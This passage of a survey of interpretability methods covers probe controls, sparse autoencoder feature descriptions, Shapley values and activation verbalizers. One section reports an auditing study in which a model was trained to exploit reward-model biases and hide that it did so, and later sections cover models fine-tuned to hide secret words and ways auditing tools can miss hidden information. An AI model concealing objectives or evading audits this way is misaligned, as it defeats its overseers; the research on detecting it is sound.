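Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need controls but object to this one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the task rewards pure memorisation and differs greatly from natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the proposed probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper argues that activations can help predict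 even random tags because they encode which word is present, so a high control score is not entirely due to the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead scores a probe by how compactly the labels can be encoded using it, and reports that this removes the need to tune probes for selectivity.

A control is only useful if it allows the same shortcut the probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes had to predict whether patching an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Patches using activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The researchers trained control probes on the real labels, shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their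 controls, by an average AUC margin of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes had picked up something besides position.

### Decodable information that the model doesn't use

Even a perfectly selective probe would show only that the activations contain a property, not that the model uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing the property and measuring the damage. They trained a linear probe with weights $W_1$ and projected the activations so that this probe could no longer read anything from them:

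$$W_1 P_1 h = 0,$$

where $h$ is an activation and $P_1$ the projection. They trained a second probe on what remained, removed its directions too, and continued until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's final layer then had to predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. All figures in the table are percentages.

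| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words correct after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

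The probes could detect where phrases start and end, yet removing this information made BERT's word predictions slightly better. Someone who saw only the probe results might have thought BERT used its knowledge of phrase structure to make those predictions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only 0.085, though six points are too few to show whether the two are correlated.

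The random control matters most for grammatical relations. Removing information about them meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct relations back and retrained the final layer, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure must have removed other information too. The evidence for parts of speech is much stronger, because random removal did far less damage and restoring the tags brought accuracy back to about its original level or higher.

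BERT could see the words it was predicting in these tests. When the researchers hid those words, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than those from random removal, so BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when the words are hidden. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and only at one layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using the boundaries before that layer.

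### Descriptions of sparse features

A probe can find only what someone thought to label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for structure in activations without labels. An SAE turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

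Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero, and training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. A feature is active when its entry is above zero, and it then adds its direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) to the rebuilt activation. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something the network represents.

An SAE often has tens of thousands of features, and they have no names, so researchers show a language model the passages on which a feature is most active and ask it for a description. They then score the description by having a language model use it to predict where the feature will be active in other passages.

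This procedure compares a summary of some texts with more texts, without testing what the feature does in the network. Suppose a feature is active on the word "tasks". The description "words for jobs and duties" will score well whether the network uses the word's meaning in later computations or only passes the word along.

### Good scores from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the procedure to Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing their weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on both the trained and the randomized models, then had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe 100 features from each SAE and test the descriptions.

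In many settings, the random networks scored close to the trained ones, especially among the larger models. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower. Scores fell to near chance in a control that replaced each word's input vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

This control suggests where the structure comes from. A random network still gives the same word similar activations each time. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case. Suppose the network's input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of causes, such as which topics or words are present. A random layer with weights $W$ produces

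$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which has the same sparse causes, only along different directions. An SAE can then recover the structure of the language even though the network has learned none of it. Real networks are not linear, and Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random ones may also make their inputs sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

A language model's descriptions of features can sound convincing even when the features come from a random network. In a random network that had kept its trained word vectors, one feature was active on the word "tasks". Its description began "Nouns mostly referring to tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished". In a completely random network, another feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as nouns for individuals or entities that possess something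 or have authority over it, which isn't a good summary of the passages.

Average scores missed a difference between the trained and random networks. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while in random ones they still responded to only one or a few. Only trained networks had features that were active on many different words and still matched their descriptions. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks. The paper was earlier titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title makes it clearer that the problem lies with the metrics.

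Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They report that their baselines nearly matched ordinary SAEs on several standard tests, including interpretability, where the scores were 0.87 and 0.90. But most of the close matches come from a "soft-frozen" version, which is only partly random. Each feature's direction starts out random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. It can still have a similarity of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a learned direction at right angles to its start, whereas two random directions in this network would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder, which determines when each feature is active, can also learn freely.

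Stricter baselines did worse on most tests. With completely fixed random directions, an SAE explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for an ordinary one. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of the features had interpretability scores above 0.7. The random encoder came closer to a trained SAE on a test of whether a single feature can detect a concept such as a text's sentiment or topic, with 65% accuracy against 70% for the trained SAE and 50% for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance, much as CLIP bottlenecks built from random dictionary phrases were accurate.

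Other work gives more reason to trust features that reappear when training is repeated. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Removing features that reappeared in nearly every run harmed GPT-2's word predictions far more than removing four times as many that almost never reappeared. Descriptions of unstable features used the word "substring" more often than descriptions of stable ones (39% against 11%) and "phrase" less often (4% against 32%).

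Features could reappear because all 96 SAEs were given the same texts. The removal test is better evidence than reappearance because it intervenes on GPT-2. However, it removes many features at once, so it can't confirm any single feature's description.

Descriptions can also fail by leaving out a feature's effect. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne report that 38% of descriptions from Delphi, an automatic pipeline, were faulty, partly because Delphi misidentified features that are better understood through the model's output. They then asked interpretability researchers to write descriptions after testing prompts and artificially activating the features. The researchers' descriptions scored 58%, and Delphi's scored 84%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider this weak evidence of a ceiling on what such scores can measure. If the score checks only where a feature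 is active, it doesn't credit researchers for finding out what the feature does.

A close fit to the texts is an advantage when the goal is to study the texts themselves. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses SAE features to compare collections of documents and find unexpected correlations in them. For this purpose, a feature only has to pick out a real difference between the documents, whether or not the network relies on it.

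### An audit that may have been a search

The choice of texts can also determine whether an SAE helps find something hidden in a model. To test whether auditors can find such things, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a secret objective. They first trained it on synthetic documents about reward models, the networks that grade a language model's answers during training. The documents described an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of these networks, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor, either a person or another language model with suitable tools, has to discover why the model behaves oddly.

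Bricken and colleagues built auditing agents for this task and found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025). According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), those agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained on texts that didn't include the synthetic documents.

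Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two possible problems. The SAE may have acted as a complicated "semantic search", in which an agent looks up a feature and finds the incriminating documents among the passages that activate it most. The activations then serve only as an index to the documents. Alternatively, the SAE may represent the model's activations properly but lack a feature for a concept that was rare in its own training texts. Agents would fail without the documents in either case, so the comparison can't show which problem occurred. One could try to distinguish them by training an SAE on the activations of an unaltered model as it reads the documents. If agents succeeded equally well with that SAE, their success would more likely come from the documents.

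The target had trained on the documents, so it may have been familiar with their content. But finding a document shows only that the model was exposed to it, not what the model learned from it or how it uses what it learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought the original grader gave too little credit for evidence from the model's internals, and they changed this in their own experiments. Under their rubric, an agent could still win with training data that described the biases, so a win alone doesn't show that the agent learned anything from the activations.

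In these runs, an SAE trained on generic text did not reliably help agents. It had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting reward models. Agents that could search only the part of the training data containing the documents often queried "reward model" and found them almost immediately. A natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in prose, helped agents without access to the documents, but it began as a copy of the target model.

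### Shapley values and background data

Shapley values need data to fill in the features that the method treats as unknown. Let $v(S)$ be the average output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the method fills in the rest. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is its average contribution over all $M!$ orders in which the $M$ features can become known:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_R \big[v(S^R \cup \{i\}) - v(S^R)\big],$$

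where $S^R$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in order $R$. Of the two ways of filling in features that Chen and colleagues compared, the conditional one uses values that tend to accompany the known ones, and the interventional one ignores the known ones.

In a small example, a model computes $f(x) = x_1$ and ignores a second feature, $x_2$. In the data, $x_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. We want to explain the output when both are 1.

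| Known features | Conditional $v(S)$ | Interventional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The third row is the only one that differs. Under the conditional method, knowing that $x_2 = 1$ implies that $x_1 = 1$, so the expected output is 1. Under the interventional method, $x_1$ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. There are two possible orders, so the conditional values are

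$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-1)\big] = 0.25, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-1)\big] = 0.25,$$

and the interventional values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-0.5)\big] = 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(0.5-0.5)+(1-1)\big] = 0.$$

The conditional method gives $x_2$ half the credit even though the model doesn't use it. This credit comes entirely from the data. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were independent, the method would give $x_1$ 0.5 and $x_2$ 0 for the same model and input. It also can't distinguish $f(x) = x_1$ from a model that computes $x_2$, because the two models give the same output on all the data. The interventional method gives all the credit to whichever feature the model uses.

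Interventional values depend on the background data too. If $x_1$ were 1 in 90% of the data, its interventional value would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, because an output of 1 would be less unusual. But a feature the model ignores gets zero whatever the background data, since changing it never changes the output.

Researchers disagree about whether to use conditional or interventional values. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that using conditional values confuses association with causation, and recommended interventional ones for almost all purposes. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional values for risk management, because the interventional method tests a model on combinations of features that never occur, which can produce implausibly large values when features are strongly correlated.

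The copied feature can illustrate this objection as well. Suppose the model instead computes

$$g(x) = x_1 + 4x_1(1-x_2).$$

In the data $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, so the second term is zero and $g$ gives the same outputs as $f$. But the interventional method also evaluates $g$ on the impossible input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, where $g$ returns 5. The values become 1.5 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, although the model's output on real data always stays between 0 and 1. These values accurately reflect the function the model computes, but a user may not care about its behaviour on inputs that can't occur.

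Chen and colleagues, who think the choice depends on the application, tested both methods on loans and genes. For loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top ones to their average. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much more. This was bound to happen, because the interventional value in a linear model is

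$$\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i-\mu_i),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its average. That is exactly how much the model's score falls when $x_i$ is set to its average. The experiment therefore shows what interventional values mean for an applicant more than it provides independent evidence for them.

The gene experiment used real measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others, which may include the true cause. Conditional values spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes.

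Conditional Shapley values can also help detect discrimination. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). When they included BMI in the explanation, conditional values gave it credit because it correlates with the other features. If a company removes a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity from its model, conditional values could similarly reveal that the remaining features stand in for it. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), some researchers want explanations to include such indirect influence, while others consider it paradoxical. The paper finds serious problems with both conditional and interventional values, because conditional values require another model of how the features are related and interventional values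 rely on unrealistic inputs.

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting an attribution into a part due to the model and a part due to dependencies between features. In the copied-feature example, one could report the interventional values, 0.5 and 0, alongside the changes due to the correlation, −0.25 and +0.25. A reader could then see that $x_2$ gets its credit from the data and that the model never used it.

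## Language models that describe activations from their own knowledge

Automatic pipelines describe a feature by summarising the texts that activate it. A more direct approach is to insert an activation into a language model and ask the model what the activation contains. Researchers call a language model used this way a verbalizer. Unlike a probe, a verbalizer doesn't need a list of labels in advance, and it can answer almost any question in plain English. But it can also answer from what it learned in its own training.

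### How an activation gets into a verbalizer

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, set out a general method. One first runs the explained model on a source prompt and saves the activation $h_i^{\ell}$ at position $i$ and layer $\ell$. One then runs a second model on a different prompt, such as "The capital of X is", and overwrites its activation at the position of X:

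$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell}).$$

The second model continues its run from layer $\ell^*$ and generates text. It can be a copy of the explained model, in which case $f$ usually leaves the vector unchanged and nothing needs training. In one demonstration, the activations came from the last word of "Alexander the Great". The descriptions of activations from early layers referred to Great Britain, those from later layers to the Great Depression, and the last ones to Alexander, which suggests that the model combines the words of the name gradually.

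The second prompt contains none of the source text, so anything specific to that text must come through the activation. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the insertion can add information that the activation didn't contain. For example, if the activation only identifies France, the verbalizer can still complete "The capital of X is" with "Paris".

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, use a similar method, with a prompt that asks the model to repeat or summarise a message and the activation in place of the message. They noticed that the model often kept writing after it had described the activation. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may contain only "Mount Everest". They therefore score each word $t_i$ by how much the activation $h$ raises its probability, given the prompt $I$ and the words already written:

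$$P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}).$$

Once the verbalizer has written "Mount Everest", the phrase "tourist attraction" may be about as likely without the activation as with it, in which case the phrase scores close to zero. But the score misses facts that the verbalizer adds before writing anything. Suppose the prompt asks which country the place is in, and the verbalizer answers "Nepal". It would have had no reason to say "Nepal" without the activation, so the word scores highly even if the activation identified only the mountain and the verbalizer supplied the country.

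*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) trains the verbalizer. Untrained methods are brittle because an activation from a middle layer looks unlike anything a model normally receives near its input. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) fine-tunes a copy of the explained model on 16,732 examples. In one example, the explained model reads "Be a pirate. What color is the sky?", and another language model, o1-preview, writes questions and answers about the instruction, such as "What is the model's goal?" with the answer "To sail the Seven Seas". The copy receives the explained model's activations from layer 15, usually at many positions at once, and learns to give that answer.

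The answers are outside information, like the captions and reviews that other explainers imitate, because o1-preview inferred them from the prompt without any evidence that the explained model represented such a goal. LIT therefore learns to give the answers a reader of the prompt would give. Pan and colleagues sometimes withheld the activations at the instruction's own words, so that the verbalizer couldn't just read "pirate" there, but it can still learn to recover the instruction from traces in the activations at later words.

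Those traces can be informative. In one test, a hidden instruction told the explained model to pretend to be a famous person. LIT received only the activations from the user's messages, yet it identified the person more often than GPT-4 did from the whole visible conversation. The lead was 18.7 percentage points when all the candidates were scientists and 2.7 points for a more varied list. The activations evidently held information that was missing from the visible conversation. But the person's name was in the explained model's input, so the result is better evidence that LIT can recover hidden text than that it can recover anything the model had worked out.

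### Answering without the activations

A verbalizer's answer can reflect the explained model's computation, the input text or the verbalizer's own knowledge. If the input mentions Italy and the verbalizer says the country's currency is the euro, it may have read the currency from the activations, or it may have recovered only the word "Italy" and supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

Li and colleagues tested whether existing benchmarks could distinguish between these. They used facts in six categories, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For an input-only baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question but no activations. The explained model and the verbalizer were copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens.

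| Method | Llama 3.1 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes scored lowest even though it produced one answer for each layer of the verbalizer and needed only one of them to be correct. On Llama, LIT beat the baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and positions (0.66 against 0.59) but did worse on the countries that foods come from (0.45 against 0.58). The verbalizers' scores are averages over layers 1 to 15, which could hide one good layer, but LIT's average at layer 15 alone was 0.61.

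Pan and colleagues had reported that LIT beat linear probes by an average of 32 points on questions of this kind. The two results are compatible, because LIT's lead may come partly from its own knowledge of currencies and athletes, which a linear probe lacks.

A tie with the input-only baseline shows that the benchmark is weak, because a high score on it is no evidence that a verbalizer reveals more than the input does. The tie doesn't show that LIT failed to use the activations or that its descriptions were false. LIT may have decoded "euro" from the activations, even though the baseline produced it from knowledge learned in training.

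LIT's scores fell sharply when Ministral had to describe Llama's activations, to between 0.00 and 0.20 in every category, although Ministral could answer 68% of the questions from the text. Ministral couldn't use its knowledge unless it could work out from the activations what the question was about. Later verbalizers transfer better between models, but *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports that they recover the gist of a text more reliably than exact facts.

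### Rebuilding the input first

LIT doesn't receive the input text, so it could match the baseline only if the activations contained enough information about that text. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a separate model, an inverter, on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from layer-15 activations. The inverter then reconstructed the benchmark's inputs, and an ordinary Llama answered the questions from the reconstructed text.

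This two-step method averaged 0.64 with the activations from every position, the same as LIT and the original text. It averaged about 0.3 with a single activation and the better of two inverters. Patchscopes scored 0.38 with all its attempts, but only about 0.1 when restricted to one source layer and one attempt.

A verbalizer could therefore succeed on this benchmark by reconstructing the input and then answering from its own knowledge, though the experiment doesn't establish that LIT does this. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a prompt is almost always recoverable from its activations, so an inverter's success is better evidence about the activations than about any particular verbalizer.

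*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses inversion as its method. A verbalizer reconstructs the text from the text's last activation without seeing any question, and a separate model answers questions from the reconstruction alone. If an answer contains a wrong date, a reader can check whether the date was already in the reconstruction or the second model added it. On short texts processed by Llama, the method scored 0.61, compared with 0.475 for LIT, 0.12 for SelfIE and 0.03 for Patchscopes.

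All these scores use the input text as the reference, so a higher score means that a method recovers more of what the explained model read. This is useful if nobody has the text, but it is little evidence of what the model did with the text.

### Invented people

To find out which model's knowledge a verbalizer reports, researchers need facts that only one of the two models has learned. Li and colleagues created such facts with PersonaQA, a set of biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a country of origin and a favourite sport. They fine-tuned the explained model, but not the verbalizer, on the biographies.

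PersonaQA has three versions. In the original, each person's attributes fit what their name suggests. The second shuffles the attributes among the people, so someone with an Egyptian name might come from Italy. The third, PersonaQA-Fantasy, uses invented names and attributes. The table shows accuracy for two of the six attributes.

| Version | Method | Country | Favourite sport |
|---|---|---|---|
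| Original | Input text only | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Original | Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Original | LIT | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Shuffled | Input text only | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Shuffled | Patchscopes | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Shuffled | LIT | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Fantasy | All three | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the original version, LIT named the right country twice as often as the input-only baseline, but its answers may not have come from the explained model's knowledge. Part of the gap arose because the baseline tended to give long answers that ran past the 20-token limit. Shuffling the attributes reduced LIT's accuracy from 0.72 to 0.03.

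Li and colleagues also found that the verbalizers' answers on the shuffled version matched the original attributes better than they matched the attributes the explained model had learned. This is the most direct evidence that the verbalizers were guessing from the names. For example, the explained model had learned that one person came from Italy, but the verbalizer instead named the country that the person's name suggested.

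The zeros for the Fantasy version are weaker evidence. To answer correctly, the verbalizer would have had to spell out a word it had never seen. The activations may not have contained the answer either, since the input was only "My name is" followed by the name. A model that can name a person's country when asked may not retrieve it every time it reads the person's name, and a faithful description would then leave the country out.

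### A verbalizer that knows more than the explained model

Li and colleagues next trained the verbalizer on the Fantasy facts as well. They expanded the set to 200 people and allowed at most ten values per attribute, which left enough examples of each value to train a linear probe. With both models trained on the facts, the average scores over the six attributes were 0.24 for LIT, 0.35 for Patchscopes and 0.25 for the probe.

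They also took a verbalizer trained on such facts and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama that had never seen the biographies. They argue that a faithful verbalizer should score zero here, because the explained model had no information about these people. LIT averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37.

If there are only ten possible answers, a verbalizer's score should be compared with what it could get by guessing, not with zero. A verbalizer that had learned the ten invented countries, but not who came from which, would be right at least 10% of the time if it picked one at random, and more often if it always named the most common one. The problem is worse for Patchscopes because it gets an attempt at every layer. If its attempts named five of ten equally common values, it would be right half the time without any information about the person, which would match its highest score in this experiment,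 0.50.

LIT gives a single answer, so its average of 0.27 is less likely to be luck. How far that is above chance depends on how evenly the values were distributed. A suitable control would be a verbalizer trained on the same biographies with the attributes randomly reassigned, so that it learned the possible answers but not which one was right for each person.

Comparing the two experiments avoids much of this difficulty, since guessing should help about equally in both. Both verbalizers scored slightly lower when the explained model had some knowledge, though they should have scored higher if they were reading it. But even the probe reached only 0.25, so there may have been little accessible knowledge to read. Li and colleagues have good evidence that these verbalizers answer from their own knowledge when the activations don't help, but weaker evidence that they would ignore a clear signal.

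They suggest a better test, using questions that the explained model and the verbalizer would answer differently. If the verbalizer switched to the explained model's answer when given that model's activations, this would be a sign that it was reading them.

### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on about a million examples, far more than LIT had used. These comprised 64,000 questions from Pan and colleagues' dataset, 336,000 yes/no questions about texts and 600,000 exercises in predicting the words just before or after the activations. Instead of overwriting the oracle's own activation $h_i$, they add the explained model's activation $v_i$ to it, rescaled to the same length:

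$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

So more than half of the training rewards reconstructing nearby text, which is what Li and colleagues' inverter did. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested the oracles on facts that the text didn't contain. They built their own shuffled PersonaQA with 100 people and fine-tuned the explained models on it. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, so their training hadn't included the new facts.

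For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% for an oracle with the full training. It reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, although the amount of training data made no clear difference for that model. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared a value, so a random guess would usually be right 3% to 5% of the time. LIT averaged about 3.5% on Li and colleagues' shuffled version, but with different models and data.

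The oracles' accuracy of 14% is low, but their own knowledge can't easily explain it. The highest accuracy they could reach is also unclear. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly but only about 55% of yes/no questions, where guessing gives 50%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not represent these facts robustly.

When an oracle knows the relevant facts, it may not need activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026) describes a test with Chinese models that conceal what they know about politically sensitive events. The oracle, which started as a copy of the same model, detected the censorship in five of nine attempts with activations and in seven of nine without them. Nine attempts are too few to show that activations make things worse, but a researcher who ran only the test with activations might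 have credited the activations for the five successes. A later version of the paper recommends also running every such evaluation without activations as a standard check.

In a related control, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, trained a model on the oracle's tasks but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this only once, early in the project, and don't consider the result strong evidence. They also point out that the control model is a copy of the explained model, so it can compute the same activations from the text. Equal performance would mean that the oracle is unnecessary when the text is available, but it wouldn't mean that the activations are uninformative.

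### Secret words

A word game provides the clearest evidence that oracles can read something from activations. Researchers fine-tune 20 copies of a model, each to give hints about a different secret word without saying it. They then take a copy's activations on a prompt such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and ask the oracle for the secret word.

All 20 copies read the same prompts, so an oracle can't tell them apart by reconstructing the text. An oracle that ignored the activations might favour one of the words, but that word would be right for only one copy in 20, so its average accuracy could not exceed 5%, whatever it knew about the world. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle reached 21%, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles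 with 8 to 27 billion parameters and obtained accuracies of 17% to 65%.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a related kind of verbalizer, reports that for one model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of copies that were hiding some other word. Anyone who tested only the copy hiding "book" would therefore have overestimated how well the method works.

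An oracle that is right 17% to 65% of the time is of limited use unless it also indicates which answers to trust. Karvonen and colleagues say that theirs often answers even when its confidence is low. Torrielli and colleagues looked for a calibrated measure of confidence, one where answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They compared five measures, each on 6,000 samples per oracle.

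Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number didn't work. In one example, where the secret word was "blue", it reported 100% for both a correct answer and a wrong one. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked much better, giving 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one. Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, which raised precision from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded about four fifths of the items.

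The best method gave the oracle the 20 candidate words and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. This separated right answers from wrong ones most reliably and more than doubled one oracle's accuracy. Torrielli and colleagues explain that in free text, generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the actual word. But an auditor rarely has a list that is sure to include what a model is hiding. The candidates' probabilities also add up to one, so the method always produces a word, even for a model without a secret.

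Choosing the layer raises a similar difficulty. One of the oracles was right 41% of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through the model, but only 6% with activations from halfway through. Torrielli and colleagues chose the layer for three of their four oracles by checking which gave the most correct answers. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't make that check.

A correct answer shows that the secret word left a trace in the activations, but not that the model was using the word at the time. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that linear probes could identify the secret word almost perfectly even when the model was answering an unrelated request. They caution that the probes may have learned to recognise each fine-tuned copy rather than its secret word. If fine-tuning leaves a persistent mark, secret words are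 probably easier to detect than facts that the model retrieves only when a task requires them.

Bersia and Gaintseva also trained oracles on the activations of models that were already hiding a word. These oracles named the word less often than an oracle trained on the original model. For models trained to give hints, and on nothing but the game, the oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for an oracle trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret. This result runs against Li and colleagues' suggestion that a verbalizer may need training on the same data as the model it describes.

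A probe could still find the word in the oracle's own activations. The oracle probably didn't report it because the word's trace was present throughout training, whatever the question and the right answer were. Since the trace didn't help predict the answers, training did not reward reporting it, and the oracle may have learned to filter it out. An auditor who trains an oracle on a suspect model could therefore make the oracle worse at finding the information hidden in that model.

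## Explanations trained by reconstructing the activation

The verbalizers in the last section learned to give answers that came from text, and their training never checked those answers against the activations they described. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which researchers at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, adds this check. One language model describes an activation in English, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must contain information about the activation, but the description could still be false.

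### The round trip

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of one language model. One copy is the explained model, which stays fixed and supplies the activations. Another becomes the verbalizer. It receives an activation $h$ in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation $z$ of at most a few hundred words. The last copy, cut off after the layer that $h$ came from, becomes the reconstructor. It reads $z$ and outputs a vector $\hat h(z)$. The training minimises the average squared error,

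$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2\big],$$

where every activation has been scaled to length one. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

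The verbalizer affects the error only through its choice of words, so it needs reinforcement learning. In the released versions for open models, each training step works as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes several explanations for each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor turns each explanation into a vector, and the explanation earns the reward $-\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2$.
3. The verbalizer becomes more likely to write the explanations that scored above the others for the same activation.
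4. The reconstructor learns, by ordinary regression, to predict $h$ from the explanations in the batch.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. In some of their early experiments, the explanations became garbled while the FVE went up.

### The warm start

Those runs failed because the verbalizer began as a plain copy of a model that had never received a middle-layer activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each one. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

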